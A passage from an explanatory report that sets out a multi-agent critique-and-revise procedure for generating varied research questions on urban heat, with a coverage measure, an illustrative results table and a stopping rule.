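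In the transcripts, participants did work that an automatic reviser might skip. One objected that an imaging method the agents had discussed wasn't validated well enough. Another left notes to check the agents' claims later. In the chat, one participant mostly pasted the agents' text into the proposal. These are good reasons to let a person reject comments, but neither study measured whether the proposals became more varied as a set.

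### A procedure for the theory, applied and data critics

Suppose a user wants twelve research questions about heat in cities. The following procedure combines the better-supported designs. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Write a reference list.** Before any drafting, someone lists 20 points that the set should cover, using published reviews and a conversation with a health officer. The writer and critics never see it. (Inference, but tests with leaked or guessed lists show that they inflate scores.)
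2. **Draft separately.** Five calls each ask for ten different questions, with a different writer persona in each call. No call sees another's output. (Tested in parts: diversity prompts and writer personas each increased variety.)
3. **Pick twelve.** Maximal marginal relevance chooses a varied subset, and the user keeps the other 38 in reserve. (Tested, with a small and uncertain advantage over random choice.)
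4. **List what is missing.** Each critic reads one question at a time and names at most three gaps, without rewriting. The theory critic looks for a missing mechanism, the applied critic for a missing user and the data critic for a missing measure. The applied critic also gets the city's heat plan, and the data critic gets its data catalogue. Critics drop any comment that would fit another question unchanged. (Separate lists tested on maths, the rest mostly inference.)
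5. **Merge by union.** A strong model combines repeated comments and removes only those it can show to be wrong. If two critics make incompatible demands, the user chooses or asks for two versions. (Union tested on maths errors and paper screening, two versions an inference.)
6. **Revise once.** Before reading the comments, the reviser records what each question already covers. It then handles all the comments together and may refuse one if it gives a reason. (Tested separately on reports and calculations, not on research questions.)
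7. **Compare the sets.** An evaluator checks the twelve questions before and after revision. As a control, the reviser also rewrites the originals without comments, using about the same number of tokens. (The measures are tested, this combination is an inference.)

For the comparison, the evaluator can adapt a measure from *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), which checks critics' comments against problems from past reviews. A judge estimates the probability that each question makes each point on the list. Then:

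coverage of the set = points whose best match is at least 0.70 ÷ all points

If all twelve questions matched the same point, every question would have a match, but the set would cover only 1 of 20 points. The evaluator also calculates a Vendi score from one-sentence summaries, so that added detail doesn't pass for new ideas, and asks a judge who doesn't know which version is which to compare their quality. The results might look like this:

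| | Before | After critique | Rewritten without critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points covered, of 20 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Points gained and lost | – | 3 gained, 1 lost | 1 gained, none lost |
| Vendi score | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Revised version preferred | – | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The revised set lost the point about social contact because the data critic turned the question about neighbours into one about ambulance calls. The user restores the original question. If the ambulance question covered nothing that the other questions miss, the set now covers 14 points. The fall in the Vendi score matters only if it is larger than the usual difference between repeated runs. To judge the design, a developer should repeat the test on about ten topics.

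The stopping rule is also an inference. After each round, the user restores the earlier version of any question whose revision removed a point from the set. Another round is worth running only if the last one covered more points than the control and any fall in diversity was within the normal variation between runs. Two rounds are the limit, since later rounds usually add little. In the example, the first round meets both conditions. If the second adds no points, the user keeps the set from the first.
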